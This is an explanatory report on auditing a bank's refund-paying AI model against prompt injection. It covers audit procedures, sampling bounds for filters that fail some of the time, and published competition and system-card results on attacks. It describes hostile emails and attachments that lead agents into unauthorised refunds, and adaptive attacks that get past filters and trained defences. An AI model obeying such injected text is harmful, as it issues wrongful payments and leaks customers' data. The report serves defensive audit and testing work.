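Auditors gather most of their evidence through four procedures. They ask people questions (inquiry), examine records, settings or code (inspection), watch someone do the work (observation), and independently carry out a control again to compare the result with the original (re-performance). The current edition of NIST's SP 800-53A (2022) groups similar work into three methods.

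| Audit procedure | Example at the bank | Nearest NIST method |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | Asking an engineer who can edit the system instructions | Interview |
| Inspection | Reading the permission settings and their change history | Examine |
| Observation | Watching a clerk decide on a refund | Examine |
| Re-performance | Running the ledger check again on a refund from March | Test |

The match is only approximate. NIST's glossary entry *Test* defines a test as exercising something under specified conditions to compare its actual behaviour with the expected behaviour, which is broader than re-performance. For example, an auditor who makes the assistant request another customer's record is testing the permission, even if nobody has made such a request before. NIST's *examine* covers observing as well as inspecting, so it appears twice in the table.

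Assessors interview people to understand something, clarify it, or find out where the evidence is, according to definitions that IT Law Wiki reproduces from an older NIST guide, SP 800-115. An auditor who asks an engineer about the refund cap should therefore find out which file contains it, and then read the file.

Auditors of conventional controls rarely have to invent their own tests. NIST can publish an assessment procedure with each new control, as it did for those added in the August 2025 release described in *Public Comments on SP 800-53 Controls*. NIST has no comparable procedure for the controls that depend on the bank's model, because the overlay for generative assistants does not exist yet.

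### Why repeating a test may not settle anything

Re-performance works best when the same input always produces the same result. Suppose the log shows that an email with a hidden instruction led the assistant to request a refund on March 12. The auditor sends the same email in July, and the assistant does not follow the instruction. The model may have given a different answer by chance, the bank may have improved the system instructions, or the provider may have replaced the model. The auditor cannot tell which of these happened from one repetition.

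The bank can usually reduce the variation by choosing settings that favour the model's most likely answer, but this does not always remove it. If the live assistant runs with more variation, test results from those settings may not apply to the replies customers receive.

Splitting the process into parts often helps. The log from March 12 should contain the exact refund request that the model wrote. The auditor can submit that request to the refund cap and the ledger check as many times as necessary, and because both are ordinary code, they should treat it the same way each time. Then only the step where the model turns the email into a request needs repeated trials and a success rate, and the auditor has to decide how many trials are enough.

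Changes by the provider are harder to deal with. If the provider has withdrawn the model that the bank used in March, the bank cannot repeat the March test. Some providers offer dated versions that stay fixed for a time. The bank should use one if it can, and record the version identifier returned with each reply. However, the identifier is only the provider's statement of which version was used, and it may stay the same when the provider changes a filter or other software around the model.

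### Missing logs

Inspection depends on good records. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) lists inadequate documentation and the lack of effective logging among the main organisational obstacles to auditing AI. The paper adds that developers often regard documentation as optional because the industry moves fast and they work on several projects at once.

At the bank, a log that holds only the customer's email and the final reply could look complete but would be of little use to the auditor, because it would not show which version of the fee policy the model read, what the system instructions were that day, or whether an attempt to use the refund tool failed.

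The bank has a good privacy reason to delete logs, since they contain customers' complaints and transactions. If it deletes the full text after 30 days, auditors who arrive in early July can read June's emails but nothing from January to May. One compromise is to keep the full text of every refund request, every email the filter flagged and a random selection of the rest. The bank would still lose most hostile emails that leaked data without triggering a refund or an alert, so the auditors would have to mention the gap in their report.

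### Watching people and questioning the model

People work more carefully when an auditor is watching. A clerk who normally approves refunds from the assistant's summary will probably open the ledger while being observed, so records of which screens the clerk opened over the previous six months are better evidence. Watching the assistant answer 20 emails shows the auditor how the parts work together, but is unlikely to reveal a failure that happens once in a thousand emails.

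During inquiry, the auditor can question the model as well as the staff. If the auditor asks why it requested a refund, the model will usually give a fluent explanation. But it generates that explanation by predicting what text comes next, as it does with all its output, and nothing guarantees that the explanation matches the computation that produced the request. If the hostile email is still in the model's input, the attacker's wording may influence the explanation too. In a new session, the model has no record of the original case and can comment only on what the auditor pastes in.

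The explanation can still be a useful lead. If it mentions a sentence in an attached invoice, the auditor can run the case many times with and without that sentence and see whether refund requests are rarer without it. Unlike the explanation alone, the results are evidence about what influenced the model.

Verma and colleagues argue that independent reviewers can audit an AI system whose workings nobody can explain, as long as its documents, data and logs are available. This holds for much of the bank's assistant. An auditor can check that the code rejected a request for €250 without knowing why the model generated it. The lack of an explanation matters more for the filter, because without a theory of how it works, the auditor can't justify assuming that the results on the test emails will hold for new emails written by an attacker.

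### What the Institute of Internal Auditors asks for

The IIA publishes a voluntary framework for auditing AI and a mandatory baseline for auditing cybersecurity. The AI framework covers governance, management and the role of internal audit, and the IIA (2024) updated it to cover generative AI and language models more fully. Its quick-start guide is a checklist for a first assessment, which the IIA expects auditors to adapt. IIA Belgium's *IIA AI Knowledge Center* (2026) describes newer support tools, including questionnaires for managers, risk specialists, the audit committee and the board.

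Questionnaires are a form of inquiry and a good way to find out who owns the assistant and whether the board knows that it can pay refunds, but the auditor still needs settings, logs or tests to support an answer such as "we filter hostile emails". IIA Spain, the institute's Spanish branch, has published an illustrative work programme for AI in business processes. It includes steps on data quality, performance measurement and the "black box factor", but none of its seven headings mentions security.

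In *The Risks of Auditing AI Without a Rulebook*, Kerr complains that guidance on auditing AI is still mostly high-level and that no single framework gives internal auditors complete guidance. Kerr recommends combining existing frameworks and testing how AI behaves in realistic scenarios. The article also promotes an accounting firm's advisory services, but the complaint seems fair, because the bank's auditors could complete the IIA's checklist without learning what to send the assistant or how to judge its response.

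Since February 5, 2026, internal auditors who follow the IIA's standards have had to apply its *Cybersecurity Topical Requirement* (2025) in assurance work on cybersecurity. The institute also recommends it for advisory work. It contains 17 requirements: four on governance, six on risk management and seven on control processes. Auditors may leave out requirements that do not apply, but must record why.

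The IIA's Cybersecurity Topical Requirement can apply even when an audit did not start as a cybersecurity audit. The *Cybersecurity Topical Requirement User Guide* (2025) gives the example of auditors who find a security risk in a web form while examining how a company pays its bills. The bank's auditors would be in the same position if they were reviewing fee refunds and learned that an email-reading assistant pays some of them.

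The requirement never mentions AI, and the user guide mentions it once, as an example of an emerging technology whose threats managers might assess. Several requirements are still useful for the assistant, such as those on user access, suppliers' controls and security throughout the life of software and services. The guide suggests reviewing suppliers' SOC reports before and throughout the relationship.

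The requirement does not cover prompt injection well. The IIA focuses the requirement on the external perimeter that keeps unauthorised users out, but the bank wants to receive its customers' emails. For email and similar services, the guide gives two examples of controls: blocking certain file types, such as programs, and requiring more than a password for file sharing. Neither would stop an email whose text tells the model to issue a refund. An audit team could therefore address all 17 requirements without testing the assistant with a hostile email.

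The guide also maps each requirement to NIST's catalogue and to COBIT 2019, the governance framework from the IT auditors' association ISACA. Auditors who already use COBIT can reuse their tests for areas such as access and configuration. The mapping does not provide tests for prompt injection, since the mapped requirements do not address that attack.

### One control from the Cloud Security Alliance

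The Cloud Security Alliance comes closer to a usable test. It publishes separate auditing guidelines for each role in its AI Controls Matrix, and the bank needs more than one edition because it both built the application and uses it. For AIS-11, the control on agents' boundaries, the edition for application providers directs auditors to the technical limits on what an agent can do. The Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) instead directs them to the acceptable use policy, staff training, approval of tools, monitoring and suppliers' documentation. An auditor who used only the customer edition could examine AIS-11 without looking at the refund tool's permissions.

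The procedure for AIS-15, which concerns the separation of instructions from data, is among the more detailed ones. It has three stages:

1. The auditor questions the people who design and maintain the handling of prompts, and obtains the documents that describe it.
2. The auditor defines the population of records and checks that it is complete. The population could include a log of all prompts from a given period, the stored system instructions, and the organisation's own test cases.
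3. For a representative sample, the auditor checks that labels and special characters mark off the different parts of the prompt, that the software neutralises user text that could pass for a command, and that the interface to the model keeps the parts separate.

In the third stage, the auditor also tests the model's behaviour by analysing its "responses to test prompts designed to override system instructions" and verifying that it rejects or ignores these attempts.

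The procedure combines inquiry, inspection and testing in a sensible order, and its completeness check is valuable because a sample from an incomplete log can mislead. However, the Cloud Security Alliance marks the behavioural test "if applicable", but not the checks on labels and separators. Those checks are easier to perform, but labels alone do not make a model resist attacks. Auditors should therefore treat the behavioural test as compulsory for an assistant that can move money.

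The result can also depend on which population the auditor samples. A sample from the live log would consist mostly of honest complaints, so it would show whether the labels are consistent but barely test the model's resistance to attack. The bank's own test cases would include attacks, but only those its engineers thought of. The Alliance does not set a sample size, a number of attempts per prompt or a pass mark. It also places the hostile text in the "user input", although an attacker may also hide it in an invoice or alter the fee policy.

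The bank's auditors could fix most of this with a narrower step. They would send an agreed set of hostile texts to the version of the assistant that customers use, placing each text in an email body, an attachment and a retrieved page. They would repeat each case a set number of times and count every refund request that the customer's real transactions do not justify. They would still have to decide for themselves how many texts to use and how many times to repeat each case.

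Methods that rely more on interviews have been tried on real systems, at least on a small scale. Kim and colleagues wrote questions for each group involved in an AI system and a matrix for scoring how mature its practices are. They applied these to a document-tagging tool at a large company and a tool that allocates housing assistance at a public agency, and interviewed six experts about the method. They consider the results early evidence that the method is usable and finds problems specific to each system. Neither trial tested security, so the method is more useful to the bank for finding out who knows what than for judging the filter.

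### What public auditors have examined

Public auditors have published very little on the security of generative AI. The closest example is *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026), in which the inspector general of the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) reported on an inspection on May 12. According to MeriTalk, the department's rules require every IT system to have a formal approval, called an authorisation to operate, and a record in the department's security tracking system. The inspectors compared the department's AI uses with those rules and with deadlines from the White House budget office.

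ExecutiveGov reports that auditors at the US Department of Agriculture found 73 of 82 AI uses had no authorisation and no record in the tracking system. Two of the nine authorised systems lacked required security documents, leaving seven with both authorisation and the documents. The department had also missed deadlines for a generative AI policy and for minimum safeguards on its most critical systems. FedManager's *USDA AI Oversight Lags as Watchdog Warns of Cybersecurity Gaps* adds that the department had no formal process for tracking its AI inventory. The inspection was not limited to generative systems, since the department uses AI for tasks such as estimating crop yields.

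These findings come from checking records, which provides stronger evidence than reading policies but does not test whether a control resists an attack. A system's authorisation status does not establish how well it is protected against hostile prompts or other attacks, so the inspector general concluded only that the department's AI "could be vulnerable". The comparison is still worth copying because it needs no AI expertise and two auditors would get the same count.

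VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) covers generative AI but focuses on patient safety. The inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs examined two general-purpose chat tools that more than 15,000 staff were using. The reviewers looked beyond policies and identified 135 prompts in an internal application that staff use to share them, according to The HIPAA Journal's *VA OIG Identifies Lack of Oversight of VA GenAI Chat Tools*. They found that the department did not centrally evaluate these prompts or their output, even though staff could apply the output to clinical decisions.

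The inspector general recommended stronger oversight, an assessment of whether the tools count as high-impact, and monitoring of AI risks within existing patient safety programmes. Nextgov's *VA’s AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says* (2026) reports that the department agreed in principle to the oversight review and fully to the rest. A security auditor could also inspect shared prompts, because they show what staff actually do with a tool and because a malicious one could reach many users at once.

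In Australia, the Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025) covered the state's AI policies and the controls on QChat, a generative assistant for government employees, and on a system that recognised images of drivers using phones or not wearing seatbelts. The audit concerned ethical risk, not security. Everingham reports in *QChat AI tool deployed without proper safeguards* that the transport department had not completed an ethical risk assessment for QChat, set up monitoring controls or used the dashboards available for tracking activity. By then, nearly 19,000 users across the government had held more than 383,000 conversations with it.

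The dashboards were a real control that went unused, which an auditor reading only the policy would have missed. The state's auditors also recommended giving departments that use tools such as QChat access to content safety information, according to Queensland Parliament. The bank needs the same information, because it cannot monitor what its provider's filters block unless the provider shares the results.

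These three audits mainly found missing approvals, evaluation and monitoring, which auditors can establish without attacking a model. It makes sense to look for such gaps first because they are common and hard to dispute. But none of the three audits gives the bank a tested example of how to audit resistance to prompt injection.

### An audit programme for the bank's assistant

The auditors should begin with the log, because most of the later steps depend on it. They can use the bank's ledger to list every refund the assistant's account paid between January and June, look for the matching tool call in the log, and then check each refund call in the log against the ledger. They can also compare the number of emails on the mail server with the number in the log. A payment without a matching tool call means that the logging failed or that someone else used the account, and the auditors need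 to know which before they rely on any sample from the log.

The programme below covers six controls. The last applies to refunds that the assistant refers to a clerk instead of paying them directly. A dagger (†) marks a step that has no accepted method.

| Control | Risk | Procedure | Evidence to keep | What counts as an exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access permission | Injected text retrieves another customer's record | Inspect the settings and their history; request a forbidden record from a test copy; search the log for such access | Exported configuration, change history, the tool call and the response | Any time at which the account could open another customer's record |
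| Refund caps | An attacker obtains large or repeated refunds | Read the code; submit requests at and just above each cap, including two at the same moment; recalculate monthly totals from the ledger | Code version, tool calls, responses, ledger extract | One payment above either cap |
| Ledger check | The bank refunds a charge that it never made | Replay recorded refund requests and some with invented charges; look for periods when the check was off | Tool calls, code version, deployment records, results | One refund without a matching charge, or any period without the check |
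| Change approval | Someone alters the instructions, fee policy or model without review | Compare the versions in the log with the approved ones; † look for changes that the provider made under the same model name | System instructions, policy pages, model version, approvals and dates | Any version that went live before approval; † an unexplained shift in the model's behaviour |
| Injection filter | Hostile text reaches the model | Confirm that the filter read every email and attachment; † send hostile texts repeatedly and measure how many get through | Complete prompts, all outputs, filter results, model and filter versions, configuration, tool calls | Any message that bypassed the filter; † a miss rate above the bank's limit |
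| Staff approval | A clerk approves a wrongful refund | Check whether clerks opened the ledger before deciding; † place invented requests in the queue and count approvals | The screen the clerk saw, the assistant's output, ledger views, decision and time taken | Any approval without a look at the ledger; † too many approvals of invented requests |

Auditors can use existing methods to test the access permission, the caps and the ledger check. These controls are fixed rules, so auditors can usually trace an exception to the code or the settings. For example, if an engineer switched off the ledger check for nine days in March, the deployment records should show it, and auditors can then examine every refund from those days instead of a sample.

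Each remaining control has one step on which competent auditors could disagree. To detect an unannounced change of model, the bank could send the provider the same prompts every week and compare the answers. But answers vary even when the model stays the same, and auditors have no agreed rule for how large a difference indicates a new model. They also have no standard set of hostile emails for testing the filter, and no agreed number of attempts or pass mark.

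Clerks who know about planted refund requests may become more careful, so the test can improve the behaviour it measures. That is good for the bank, but it makes the result a poor guide to how the clerks performed from January to June. The auditors also have to make sure that approving a fake request does not pay out real money. NIST warned more generally in the 2014 edition of its guide that some assessment procedures may disrupt the live systems an organisation depends on.

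For every test that involves the model, the auditors should keep all the attempts on file so that a reviewer can see how often the attack succeeded. Without the complete file, the reviewer could not tell that four successful attacks came from 500 attempts, or that a refusal shown in a screenshot followed nine successful attacks. The file should also let another auditor rebuild the exact text that the model received. It will then contain customers' data and working attacks on the bank, so few people should have access to it.

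Auditors should record an exception against the control that failed, even if another control prevented a loss. If a hostile email passes the filter and the ledger check blocks the refund, the exception is still recorded against the filter. Testing the fixed rules, such as the ledger check, first is also sensible, because the filter's miss rate matters more if one of them failed. If the ledger check was off for nine days, the auditors need to know how many hostile emails passed the filter on those days, and the log may be the only place to find out.

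## Testing controls that fail some of the time

Before the bank's auditors test the injection filter, they have to decide how many hostile texts to send, how many times to repeat each one, and how many misses to accept. These questions hardly arise for the €200 refund cap, because a few well-chosen requests can show whether it works.

### Why one test can be enough for the refund cap

In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of listed companies. Under its auditing standard *AS 2201*, auditors who have tested a fully automated control may rely on it in later years without repeating the test, if they verify that the control hasn't changed and keep testing the wider controls over program changes, access and computer operations. The PCAOB calls this "benchmarking", which is unrelated to the benchmarks that AI developers use to compare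 models.

The practice rests on a premise in AUASB's *ASA 315* (2021), an Australian auditing standard, which lists an organisation's ability to "consistently apply predefined business rules" among the benefits of IT. Code that rejects a €250 refund in March will also reject one in April, and will reject a €251 refund too. "One test" therefore means one test for each path through the code, and a few requests can represent every request the assistant might make.

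Even then, a control can stop working without any change to its code. The PCAOB gives the example of a control that was designed for a file with only positive amounts and fails when the file starts to include negative ones. The bank's cap might have a similar flaw. If the code only checks whether a number exceeds 200, and the bank starts paying some refunds in pounds, the assistant can pay out £200, which is more than €200.

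The premise does not hold for the injection filter. The filter can give a different result when it checks the same email again. It has no written rule separating the emails it catches from those it misses, so catching one email is weak evidence that it will catch another with different wording. The condition that nothing has changed is also hard to verify when the provider can replace the model. The PCAOB considers its strategy especially effective for purchased software that is very unlikely to change, and a rented model is much more likely to change.

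Auditors already know how to deal with controls that work inconsistently, because people operate many of the controls they test. A 2010 standard reproduced by Chartered Accountants Ireland warns that auditors cannot assume consistency in manual controls, which people can bypass, ignore or override. PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 12* tells auditors who rely on such controls to test how consistently staff apply them. The international standard *ISA 330* also requires more persuasive evidence the more auditors rely on a control. Auditors should therefore choose a sample for the filter as they would for a manual control, even though it is software.

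### How many trials support which claim

Suppose the filter misses a share *p* of hostile emails, and the auditors send *n* of them. If the trials are independent, the chance that the filter catches every one is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A high miss rate makes a clean result unlikely, so the auditors can ask how high *p* could be before a clean result would happen less than 5% of the time. They set (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and solve for *p*:

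*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

This value is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after *n* trials without a failure.

| Trials, all without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

For samples of more than about 25, dividing three by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer. A single test is useless for the filter because, as the top row shows, a filter that misses almost every hostile email could still catch one. Even a filter that catches all 25 emails in a sample, a common size for manual controls, could still miss one hostile email in nine.

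Auditors who use this method repeatedly will set the bound too low in at most 5% of cases, provided that the assumptions hold. This does not mean that there is a 95% chance that this particular filter's rate is below the bound. That probability would also depend on what the auditors believed before the test.

One miss in 59 trials raises the upper bound to about 8%, and the auditors would have needed 93 trials to keep it at 5%. When the bank's engineers sent 500 hostile emails and four triggered a refund, the observed failure rate was 0.8%, but the upper bound was about 1.8%. An auditor who reports only the 0.8% leaves out this uncertainty.

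### What the formula assumes

The calculation is valid only if the trials are independent, the system stays the same throughout, the judge notices every failure, and the sample is drawn at random from the population that the conclusion is about. The auditors can check some of these conditions.

Auditors can overstate their evidence if they count repeats of the same text as independent attempts. Suppose they send 30 different texts ten times each and the filter catches all 300. If the filter treats a given text much the same way every time, they have 30 pieces of evidence, and the upper bound on the miss rate is 9.5%, not 1%. If the filter instead misses four of the 300 attempts and all four used the same text, the auditors should conclude that wording matters and count texts instead of attempts, because the chance of this happening with independent attempts is about one in 50,000. For a fixed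 budget, new texts generally add more evidence than extra repeats. Some repeats are still necessary, because an attacker can resend an email that the filter caught.

A deeper problem is that the required random sample can easily miss rare attacks. Suppose the bank received 60,000 emails between January and June, and 12 of them were hostile. A random sample of 299 would have only about a 6% chance of including any of the hostile emails. If the auditors found no failures, they could correctly conclude that the assistant handles ordinary mail well, with an error rate below 1%, but they would have learned almost nothing about how it handles attacks. Including all 12 in the sample would not help either, because the next attacker can write an email unlike any of them.

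A random sample therefore measures ordinary reliability, which matters because data can leak without an attacker. To measure resistance to attack, somebody has to write attacks, and the bound then applies only to attacks like those. The auditors also cannot infer resistance from a half-year without reported incidents. The PCAOB says more generally that the absence of errors in the accounts does not establish that a control is effective, and that auditors must test the control directly.

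### A low rate and a patient attacker

If a filter misses 1% of hostile emails and each attempt is independent, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of succeeding at least once. After 299 attempts, the chance is 95%. Auditors use the same equation, so they need as many trials to rule out a 1% miss rate as an attacker needs to exploit one.

Published figures can be used to test whether attempts behave this way. Gray Swan, a company that runs competitions in attacking AI systems, measures how often an attacker gets at least one attack through in a given number of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's results for one Claude model from 2025. The other rows come from system cards, the documents in which developers report tests of their models. The GPT-5.6 Sol figures are from Anthropic's July 2026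 card for Claude Opus 5, and the rest are from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September. The last column gives the rate predicted from the single-attempt rate if attempts were independent. The rows come from different versions of the test, so they cannot be used to rank the models.

| Model | One attempt | Several attempts | Prediction if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
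| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% in 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% in 100 | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% in 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 4.8% in 15 | 6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 1.0% in 15 | 1.5% |

Attackers succeeded less often than they would have if attempts were independent, by a wide margin in the rows for Opus 4.5 over 100 attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol. Rounding could account for the gap in the last row and most of the gap in the row for Claude Opus 5. The large gaps probably arise because some situations are much easier to attack than others. If one of ten assistants gave in to half of all attacks and the other nine never did, the average success rate would be 5%. Independent attempts at that rate would have a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 100, but 100 attempts on each assistant would break only one of the ten.

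This offers the bank little reassurance, because it has one assistant and does not know whether it is the weak one. The formula also assumes a constant chance of success, but real attackers learn from their failures, so their chance can rise with each attempt. The 63% figure is best used as a warning that a small chance of success per attempt can become a large one over many attempts, not as a forecast for the bank.

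### Benchmarks, penetration tests and red teaming

A benchmark is a fixed set of inputs with a rule for scoring the results. It is easy to repeat, so the bank could run one on every new version of the filter and see whether the score falls. But the attacks in a benchmark do not adapt to the defence, and engineers who know them can tune the filter to catch them.

In a penetration test, specialists look for ways into a system within an agreed scope and time, and report the weaknesses they find. They might discover that any program on the bank's network can call the refund tool without an email. In red teaming, testers pursue something an attacker wants, such as a wrongful refund, and are free to change their approach each time an attempt fails. The testing can be done by people, programs or both. Sellers of these services use the names loosely, so the auditors should look at what the testers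 did and, above all, whether they adapted their attacks to the defence.

Microsoft's red team also distinguishes red teaming from benchmarking in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (January 2025). Benchmarks help compare systems on known problems, while red teaming can uncover kinds of harm that no benchmark covers yet. The team found that attackers seldom need sophisticated mathematics, because simple hand-written attacks often work. It also found that weaknesses in the surrounding software, such as an outdated video-processing component in one case, matter as much as the model. The team says that the work of securing an AI system is never complete, which is a good reason to test again after changes. The paper relies on case studies and does not give success rates, so it is more useful for deciding what to look for than for estimating how often attacks succeed.

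### Published defences against attackers who adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) showed that how well a defence works depends heavily on whether the attacker adapts to it. The researchers, several of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against prompt injection or jailbreaks, which are attempts by users to get forbidden content from a model. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero, usually after testing with fixed sets of known attacks or with automated attacks that were not tailored to the defence.

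The researchers mostly attacked with programs that work in a loop. Each program writes a hostile text, scores the system's response, keeps the most promising attempts and writes new versions of them. The researchers also held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

| Kind of defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting (3 defences) | Adds instructions or markers around the text | Above 95% |
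| Training (3) | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% to 100% |
| Filtering (4) | Uses a separate model to flag hostile text | Above 90% for three, 71% for one |
| Hidden checks (2) | Relies on something the attacker supposedly does not know | 95% for one with full knowledge of the method; the other failed every time |

Two of the prompting defences had let through as little as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks. The attack success rate against one of the trained models rose from 2% to 96%. The human competitors beat every challenge they were set. Nasr and colleagues compared them with the search program on a subset of cases, and people collectively succeeded in all of these while the program succeeded in 69%.

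The row on filters is the most relevant to the bank. Many of the successful texts contained nothing obviously harmful and looked like ordinary office notes, so a filter could not have flagged them without also blocking much legitimate mail. Combining several filters did not solve the problem. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful because they stop unsophisticated attacks, which the bank probably receives more often than sophisticated ones.

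These percentages do not predict how often a hostile email would get past the bank's filter, because the programs tried many versions of each attack and kept the best. The attackers also had generous computing resources, and when attacking a filter, the program could see how confident it was in each decision, which an outsider emailing a bank could not. The researchers tested the defences on different tasks, so comparisons between them are unreliable. For most of the prompt injection tests, they used 80 office and travel cases from a benchmark and left out its banking tasks as less realistic. The study does establish that a defence can stop nearly all fixed attacks and still offer almost no resistance to an attacker who adapts. If the bank's filter has only faced a fixed list of attacks, the auditors should treat its score only as a check that the filter is running.

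### The 2025 competition

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports on a much larger contest that Gray Swan held with the UK AI Security Institute between March 8 and April 6, 2025. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800, making about 1.8 million attempts against agents built on 22 models, in 44 simulated settings with made-up tools and data. They could refine their attacks after seeing the agents' responses. More than 62,000 attempts made an agent break its rules, and every model failed repeatedly.

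That is about 3.4% of attempts, but the researchers also give an average success rate of 12.7% per session, meaning a whole conversation with an agent. A supplier could correctly quote either figure. Direct attacks, in which the user was the attacker, succeeded in 5.7% of sessions. Indirect attacks, hidden in material that the agent read, succeeded in 27.1%. The gap was wider for forbidden actions, such as an unauthorised payment, at 4.2% for direct attacks and 36.8% for indirect ones. The bank's auditors should therefore test invoices and retrieved pages as thoroughly as the body of the email.

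The researchers then tried 4,700 of the successful attacks on 19 models, including some not in the contest. Most models broke their rules in nearly all 44 settings within 10 to 100 attempts. Because the attacks had already worked somewhere, this measures what an attacker with a stock of proven attacks can do, not a beginner's chances. Attacks that beat the more resistant models tended to work on others too, and models from the same developer shared weaknesses. This is direct evidence against multiplying the miss rates of a filter and an assistant built on related models as if they were independent. Zou and colleagues also found little consistent relation between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack.

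In July 2026, Anthropic stopped reporting results on the benchmark made from these attacks because its models had been at or near the best possible score for several releases. This is real progress against the attacks of 2025, but it also means that a supplier with an excellent score on that benchmark now gives the bank very little evidence of security. Auditors therefore need to ask how old a set of attacks is.

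### Reading a developer's figures

Developers now publish detailed attack success rates, and the details of the tests matter more than the headline figure. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time. In September, it reported 4.8% for the same model. Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and several hundred attacks, and the September tests also included a safeguard that passes some requests to an older model. Neither figure is wrong, but if a bank compared one supplier's July result with another's September result, the difference would reflect the tests as much as the models.

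Claude Fable 5.1 has a safeguard against misuse for hacking that hands suspicious requests to Claude Opus 4.8. This handover made no noticeable difference on Gray Swan's broader test, but it had a larger effect in a separate test on coding tasks, where Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. It succeeded in 9.26% of all attempts and at least once in 31 scenarios, but no attack succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The safeguard had in effect replaced the model with one that was easier to attack, which a test of Fable 5.1 alone would have missed. With Anthropic's injection filters switched on, the attacker succeeded in 2.05% of attempts and at least once in 18 scenarios.

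Attack success also depends on the setting. VentureBeat reports that none of 200 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with safeguards. The bank's assistant calls tools and does not click through screens, so the coding result may be more relevant to it, but neither test included refunds, customers' complaints or the bank's instructions.

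Different tests can even rank the same models in opposite orders. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that indirect attacks in OpenAI's own tests succeeded 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, making Sol the weakest of the three. In the Gray Swan results that Anthropic published in July, Sol was the strongest, with an attack success rate of 20.0% within 15 attempts, against 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna. A bank choosing the most secure version would pick Luna based on OpenAI's results and Sol based on Gray Swan's. TechRepublic adds that OpenAI's figures are not the probability of a breach in a live system.

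A test in which no attack succeeds is easy to misread. In a test of web browsing in July, Anthropic found that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in any of 129 scenarios when its strongest safeguards were on. The Decoder reported the result in *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The attacker had ten attempts in each scenario. If all 1,290 attempts were independent, the upper bound on the attack success rate would be 0.2%. But attempts in the same scenario resemble each other, so counting the 129 scenarios is safer and gives a bound of 2.3%. Anthropic also chose the scenarios, so the bound applies only to similar ones. The result is impressive, especially since attacks succeeded in 11 scenarios without the safeguards, but some web pages could still defeat the safeguards.

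### What a failed or a successful attack proves

If a tester gets the bank's assistant to pay one wrongful refund, the auditors know that such an attack is possible against that version with those settings. They do not know how common such weaknesses are, because red teamers deliberately look for weak points and their success rate reflects their skill and persistence. The refund disproves any claim that the assistant cannot be tricked, but the assistant may still meet a criterion that allows a few failures.

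A failed attack supports a weaker conclusion than a successful one. Nasr and colleagues write that the most an evaluation can do is "fail to prove that the defense is broken". The strength of the evidence depends on who the testers are and how hard they try. If experienced attackers read the filter's documentation, work for ten days and rewrite their texts after every refusal, their failure is strong evidence that the filter works. A failure after an afternoon with a list of attacks from the internet is almost no evidence. The auditors can check the testers' ability by having them first attack a copy of the assistant with the filter switched off. If the testers cannot break that copy either, their failure against the filter is not evidence that it works.

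The auditors also have to decide whether a miss is a failure of design or of operation. If the filter scanned a hostile email and let it through, it operated as designed, but too many such misses mean the design is inadequate. If the filter didn't scan the email because an engineer had switched the filter off, the failure is one of operation. A single miss within the limit the bank set beforehand is neither kind of failure, but the auditors should still record it and find out whether an attacker could repeat it at will.

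### Setting a tolerable rate

The tolerable rate is the highest failure rate at which a control still counts as effective. The bank can derive it from the harm that one successful attack causes. Its loss limit is €5,000 a month and each refund is capped at €200, so it can tolerate 25 wrongful refunds a month at the maximum amount. If it expects up to 1,000 hostile emails a month, the limit seems to allow 2.5% of them to succeed.

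That rate is too high, because the bank would then average 25 wrongful refunds a month, and chance alone would push losses over the limit in more than four months out of ten. To stay within the limit in 95% of months, the bank should expect no more than about 18 wrongful refunds a month, which makes the tolerable rate 1.8%. The auditors could support that rate by testing 165 different hostile emails, if none succeeded. The engineers' result of four in 500 has an upper bound of 1.8%, right at the tolerable rate.

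This rate applies to the whole path from email to refund. The filter's own limit can be higher if other controls stop some of the emails it misses. For example, if the model and the ledger check together block nine in ten of the hostile emails that pass the filter, the filter could miss 18% and the bank would still meet its target. The auditors would have to measure that block rate with emails that got past the filter, since those may also be harder for the model to recognise.

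The calculation is weak because it treats the 1,000 emails as separate attempts by people who do not learn, whereas one attacker who finds a text that works can send it a thousand times. The bank therefore needs a second calculation that assumes the filter misses everything. Suppose program code limits each customer's refunds to €400 a month. An attacker would then need 13 accounts to push the loss above €5,000, so the auditors need to find out how easily someone could open or take over that many. If it is easy, the bank needs a lower limit or a block on repeated attempts, because a better filter will not solve the problem.

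The bank calculated the filter's tolerable failure rate by assuming that a successful attack costs at most €200, so it cannot tolerate any failure of the refund cap. One payment of €250 would invalidate every rate the bank derived from that figure.

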